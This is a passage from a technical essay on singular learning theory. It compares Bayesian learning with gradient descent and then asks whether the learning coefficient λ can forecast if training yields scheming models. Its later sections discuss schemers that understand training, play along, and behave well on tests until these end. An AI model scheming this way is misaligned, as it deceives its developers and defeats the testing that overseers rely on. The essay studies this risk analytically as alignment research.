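times its own gradient, whereas it would move at −1 times its gradient if we adjusted c directly. Near zero the factor is tiny, and progress almost stops.

Suppose the loss is half the squared gap between c and the true slope, and measure training time as the number of steps multiplied by their size. If the true slope is 1 and training starts at u = 0.01, so that c is one millionth, c reaches 0.9 after about 33 units of time. Adjusting c directly takes 2.3 units. If u starts below zero, gradient descent with small steps never reaches 0.9, because c rises towards zero and stalls there, even though some positive values of u give a lower loss. A Bayesian learner whose prior is positive for every value of u doesn't get stuck, because it doesn't have to pass through the weights in between.

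When the true slope is zero, gradient descent takes 6.9 units of time to go from a slope of 1 to 0.001 if we adjust c, and about 830 if we adjust u. The flat region around u = 0 slows gradient descent, but it also gives the zero function its low λ, so a Bayesian learner needs less data to learn that function.

Besides the speed of training, coordinates can determine which function it finds. In the earlier model with f(1) = s·b and f(2) = b, all the data concern input 1, where the true output is zero, so gradient descent only has to make s or b zero. In the network with s = a², training with very small steps leaves a² − 2b² unchanged. If this quantity is positive, b ends at zero, but if it is negative, a ends at zero and b keeps a nonzero value. Training similarly conserves 3u² − v² in the network with b = v³ and s² − b² in the plain one.

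The table compares gradient descent with the earlier Bayesian learners. Each entry is the probability that f(2) is within 0.1 of zero. Gradient descent starts from weights drawn uniformly over the same ranges as the flat priors, and its training data contain no noise.

| Network | Bayesian, 1,000,000 observations | Bayesian, limit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = a², b | 30% | 32% | 38% |
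| s = u, b = v³ | 99% | 100% | 83% |
| s, b | 69% | 100% | 52% |

Gradient descent ranks the three networks in the same order as the measure does, so the measure is a useful guide here. But gradient descent never makes f(2) certain, because further observations of input 1 do not change where training ends.

The result of gradient descent depends on the starting weights. If we make them all ten times smaller, f(2) ends within 0.1 of zero in every run of all three networks, because training only shrinks the weights from there. The Bayesian learner with b = v³ has a limit of 100% under every positive prior, but gradient descent has no comparable invariance to its initialisation.

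### The optimiser as another choice

Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step using the Fisher information, does not depend on the coordinates. With c = u³, the correction cancels the factor of 9u⁴ wherever u isn't zero, so c moves as it would if we adjusted it directly. Natural gradient descent plays the same role for gradient descent as the Jeffreys prior does for Bayesian learning.

Scherlis and Belrose suspect that it would have a similar drawback. Optimisers like Adam adapt the step size for each weight and often generalise worse than plain SGD. If such optimisers resemble natural gradient descent, they partly undo the architecture's uneven map from weights to functions and so lose some of the preference for simple functions. This is a conjecture, and the effect may be small. Mingard and colleagues tested four adaptive optimisers, including Adam, and found that the results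 of all four agreed fairly well with the Bayesian probabilities.

Anyone who appeals to practice therefore has to include the optimiser, its step size and batch size, and the initialisation along with the architecture. Developers do fix all of these, so the reply still holds in principle. But λ describes only the architecture's contribution, and the other choices can have a large effect. In the experiment with 16 digits, Peleg and Hein raised the accuracy of SGD by almost 13 percentage points just by changing the initial weights.

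### Language models

Guess and check is infeasible for even a small language model. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that a network drawn at random from the initialisation distribution of the 31-million-weight Pythia model would behave like the trained model. They measured how far the trained weights can move in random directions before the predictions change noticeably. The estimate was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, and it may be far too low, because a few unusually flat directions can contain most of the volume.

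They also compared two convolutional networks with 3.4 million weights, one of which they had trained to do badly on certain held-out images. That network ended up in a smaller region than the normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the region around a single trained network is only part of the relevant volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many good solutions can together occupy a large volume even if each occupies little.

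None of these experiments tests whether training follows λ. λ is the exponent that describes how the volume shrinks with the tolerance, so measuring the volume at one tolerance doesn't determine it. The binary networks of Pakman and colleagues have no λ, because their weights can't vary continuously. Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance for Pythia and found that the volume shrank about as fast as in a regular model, with an exponent near half the number of weights, whereas sampling methods usually give much lower estimates of λ. They suggest that their Gaussian prior or their measure of error may explain the difference.

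Even an exact Bayesian learner might not follow λ at realistic amounts of data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives the example of approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a lower λ when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, are exactly zero. In trained networks, the singular values tend to decline gradually, with no clear gap between large and small. Treating the small ones as zero then gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

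The evidence that training follows the measure is therefore strongest for functions that differ greatly in volume. In image classifiers with up to a couple of million weights and thousands of clean examples, SGD usually finds the functions that occupy far more weight space than others. The evidence is weak or negative for wide networks with little data, for noisy labels, and for functions whose volumes differ only moderately.

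No comparable test seems to exist for large language models. Mingard and colleagues needed between ten thousand and a million training runs for each experiment, and nobody can afford to train a large model that often. Such models also don't fit their training text perfectly, so it isn't clear which set of weights to compare them with. Fine-tuning adds another difficulty because it doesn't start from a random draw. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating how much of the initialisation distribution leads to a given behaviour after training. This would measure the combined effect of the architecture, the optimiser and the initialisation, but they have not yet done it.

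## What a measure fixed by architecture says about scheming

The argument that scheming is likely, which Joe Carlsmith set out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), depends heavily on what training favours. A model that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals, such as getting the reward its trainers give. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it pursue that goal later. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

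Carlsmith does not endorse this strict version. He notes that gradient descent might actively favour one kind of model, and he warns against treating the possibilities as equally likely without facts about what neural networks favour. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version isn't especially principled, but it accounts for a good part of his roughly 25% estimate that a model would scheme. The estimate is for a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained with ordinary pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version still relies on a nearly uniform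 prior.

Evan Hubinger's version, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, is about ways of building a model. A model that behaves well could be like Christ, whose own goals are the ones God wants; like Luther, who looks up the right goals in the Bible; or like Pascal, who cares about something else and behaves well because he fears punishment. Hubinger argues that there is essentially one way to be Christ, more ways to be Luther, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, so specifying some Pascal or other takes the fewest bits.

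Taken literally, "one way to be Christ" is false for a neural network, because the 100 units of a hidden layer can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders without changing the function. This doesn't favor the Christ model, because the Pascal model's units can be reordered in just as many ways. But it means we have to compare how much weight space each model occupies, as Hubinger suggested in his reply to Belrose and Pope.

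### From goals to weights

If an honest model and a scheming model fit the training data equally well, the posterior odds between them depend on the difference between their local learning coefficients (λ) and on the constant that contains the prior. With a billion data points, each a chunk of about 2,000 tokens, every unit of difference in λ changes the odds by a factor of a billion.

The number of possible goals can affect these odds in two different ways. If a million scheming goals each have their own region of weight space, the regions add up, and the odds of scheming rise by a factor of a million. This factor is part of the constant and does not grow with the data. If λ is higher by just 2/3 at the scheming solutions than at the honest one, a billion data points cancel the factor.

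The effect is much larger if a schemer's goal can vary continuously without changing its behaviour in training. The loss is then flat in every direction that changes only the goal. In the simplest case, where the loss rises quadratically in all the other directions, each flat direction lowers λ by 1/2. Twenty flat directions lower λ by 10, which favours scheming by a factor of 10⁹⁰. So the claim that a schemer could have almost any goal might be very strong evidence for scheming, but only if the goal can vary along flat directions in the weights.

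A schemer also needs machinery that an honest model may not need, to work out what the trainers want, recognise that it is in training and decide to play along. This machinery requires particular values for weights that the honest model could leave free, and each direction it fixes raises λ by 1/2 in the simplest case. Nobody knows how many directions the machinery fixes, or how many the free choice of goal opens up, in any real network. If the machinery fixed 30 and the choice of goal opened up 20, the scheming solution's λ would be higher by 5, and the odds would favour honesty by 10⁴⁵ to 1. If the machinery fixed only 10, the odds would favour scheming by the same factor.

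The constant can matter just as much. A prior that is twice as dense around one solution in each of 150 weights also changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁴⁵. The assumption of equal fit is also very demanding, since with a billion data points, a loss difference of one ten-millionth per data point matters about as much as a difference of 5 in λ.

### Equal scores from different computations

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. They point out that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing the training data. The data shape a model's internal structure only indirectly, and that structure determines what the model does in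 unfamiliar situations. So they think ordinary testing can't guarantee that a widely deployed system is safe.

They also use λ to describe how training could go wrong even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. Developers might specify that behaviour in thousands of pages, with many edge cases, while a shortcut could comply with it on most training inputs. For example, if the aligned solution has a loss lower by one millionth and a λ higher by 100, a Bayesian learner favours the shortcut until it has seen about 2.1 billion data points.

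Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that ordinary training can behave like this. Small transformers learning linear regression first approached a solution that generalised, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated λ. The simpler solution here was the one that generalised, so a low λ isn't a warning sign in itself. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suppose that the misaligned solution is the simpler one, which is plausible for a shortcut. It is less obvious for a schemer, which has to understand the intended behaviour well enough to imitate it and also pursue a goal of its own.

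No one seems to have published measurements of λ for an honest and a scheming model with the same training loss. The closest substitute is a task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). The network has to accept or reject strings of parentheses, and two rules fit all the training data. The Nested rule accepts a string only if the parentheses match up properly, as in "(())". The Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many closing as opening parentheses, including ")(". Each of the million training strings satisfies either both rules or neither, so only other strings can show which rule a network has learned.

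Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) estimated λ for 15 small transformers that had learned either Nested or Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet also calculated which training strings would raise λ more for one rule than for the other. They then added two kinds of string to the data, and the two rules still classify both kinds identically. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind and tend to close more than they have opened. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each data set and tested them on strings that only Equal-Count accepts. A network that follows Nested scores 1, and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

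| Training data | Change in estimated λ | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | much higher for Nested, about the same for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | lower for both, especially for Nested | 0.497 |

Raising λ for the Nested rule eliminated the rule, and lowering λ made it more common. This is good evidence that λ has something to do with which rule a network learns. However, Wang and Murfet had expected the "almost equal" strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, so they got the result they wanted in a way they had not predicted.

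The experiment gives less support to the formula for the odds. With a million training strings, a difference of 1 in λ should favour one rule by a factor of a million. Yet very roughly a third of the networks trained on the original data learned Nested. Either the two rules have almost the same λ, or the constant happens to cancel the difference, or training does not sample from the posterior.

### Finding a schemer to measure

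To do the same for scheming, researchers would need to know the architecture and the training data, and have weights that implement each kind of model. Finding weights for a schemer is difficult. With parentheses, anyone can show the network ")(" and see which rule it follows, but a schemer might recognise the corresponding test and behave well until it is over.

Researchers could deliberately train a schemer to measure its λ, but the local λ describes weights at a minimum of the loss, and weights trained to scheme need not be at a minimum of the ordinary training loss. Further training on the ordinary data might take them to one, or it might remove the scheming. Even if the weights reached a minimum with the scheming intact, this would give λ for only one schemer, and other schemers in the same network could have a lower λ.

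### The accuracy of the estimates

The coefficients would also have to be very accurate. With a billion data points, an error of 0.11 in the difference between them changes the odds by a factor of ten.

To estimate λ, researchers start at the trained weights and take many small steps that combine the gradient, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They then multiply the average rise in loss by a setting that acts as an effective number of data points. If the loss is flat around the solution, it rises little and the estimate is low.

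In deep linear networks, researchers can compare such estimates with exact values. Furman and Lau found good agreement in networks with up to 100 million weights, but they could not say whether the method is accurate for nonlinear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five sampling methods on linear networks of up to about the same size. Each method was right on average for some step size. But many runs of the standard method failed at the step sizes that gave accurate averages, while two adaptive methods worked over a wider range of step sizes.

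Hitchcock and Hoogland also found that the errors depend on the solution. The standard method underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at typical ones, where the adaptive methods overestimated it. This is a problem when comparing an honest model with a scheming one. If one is more degenerate than the other, their estimates can have different errors, which don't cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

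The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relationship between the estimate for a single trained model and the strength of the sampler's pull towards its starting point. It recommends comparing only estimates that use the same settings. That is feasible for two solutions in one architecture, but much harder for two architectures that need different settings to give stable results.

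The largest models in these studies are the Pythia language models. Urdshals and colleagues needed about three and a half hours on a powerful graphics processor to get one estimate for the largest model. Their estimates were in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, which they list as unrealistic values. Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of about 15 million for the model with 31 million weights.

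One reason for caution is that the sampler was exploring models that predict much worse than the original, while λ describes what happens when the error becomes very small. Urdshals and colleagues multiplied the average rise in loss by 30, so an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by about 3.3. A model with that much extra loss typically gives the correct next token about 1/28 of the probability it did before.

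Comparing two solutions in one network is easier than finding the true λ of either, because some of the errors will be the same for both. But if the estimates are around 300, a 1% error in one of them is 3 units, which changes the odds by a factor of 10²⁷. Current methods aren't precise enough to forecast scheming, although they may detect large differences.

### Training after pre-training

Even exact learning coefficients would help only if training chose solutions roughly as a Bayesian learner does. Hubinger is unsure which biases training has, so he considers two scenarios. Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on what a model happens to learn first. Under low path dependence, training reaches much the same outcome whatever path it takes. Comparing values of λ fits the low-path-dependence scenario. Carlsmith's report also contains arguments for scheming that depend on the path,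 and λ is little help in evaluating those.

The training relevant to scheming is also the kind the theory covers least. Hubinger thinks deception is unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text, and worries more about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith similarly assumes reinforcement learning in his 25% estimate. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) defines a local coefficient for reinforcement learning, using regret (how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible) as the loss. But as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, a model's actions in reinforcement learning influence its training data, so the usual assumption of independent data fails.

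### Forecasts and measurements

The geometry of weight space currently seems to support neither a high nor a low probability of scheming. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both choose numbers of free and fixed directions that fit their view, and no measurement contradicts either of them. Carlsmith's 25% is a judgement about a hazy argument, and λ gives no reason to raise or lower it.

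Others would say that a defined and measurable quantity is better than counting goals by intuition, even before anyone has measured it. In the 2024 debate, one of Hubinger's critics complained that formality had only made arguments about deception harder to assess or given them undeserved credibility. Hubinger replied that a formal version works like a proof checker, which can catch faulty reasoning but not false assumptions.

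The critic's worry is reasonable, since odds of 10⁴⁵ to 1 can be mistaken for knowledge even when they come from invented inputs. But the formula corrects an easy mistake of intuition. A long list of possible goals adds only a constant factor if each goal has its own region, while a few flat directions can matter far more. The formula also suggests experiments. Wang and Murfet changed which rule their networks learned by changing λ, without knowing the exact odds for either rule. Something similar might one day help developers choose training data that make scheming less likely.

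A measurement for one architecture would not settle the question for another. In the earlier model with two possible inputs, the same data led to opposite conclusions in two networks that could express the same functions. Even among small transformers, the share that learns Nested instead of Equal-Count depends on the architecture. If replacing one kind of attention with another changes the difference in λ between honesty and scheming by 1, the odds change by a factor of a billion.

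Hoogland says in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that different architectures often learn very similar representations from the same data. If that similarity extended to differences in λ, a result could carry over from one architecture to another. But two networks can learn similar representations and still differ in how many weights their goals leave free, so someone would have to measure the difference in λ again in the new architecture or prove that it stays the same.
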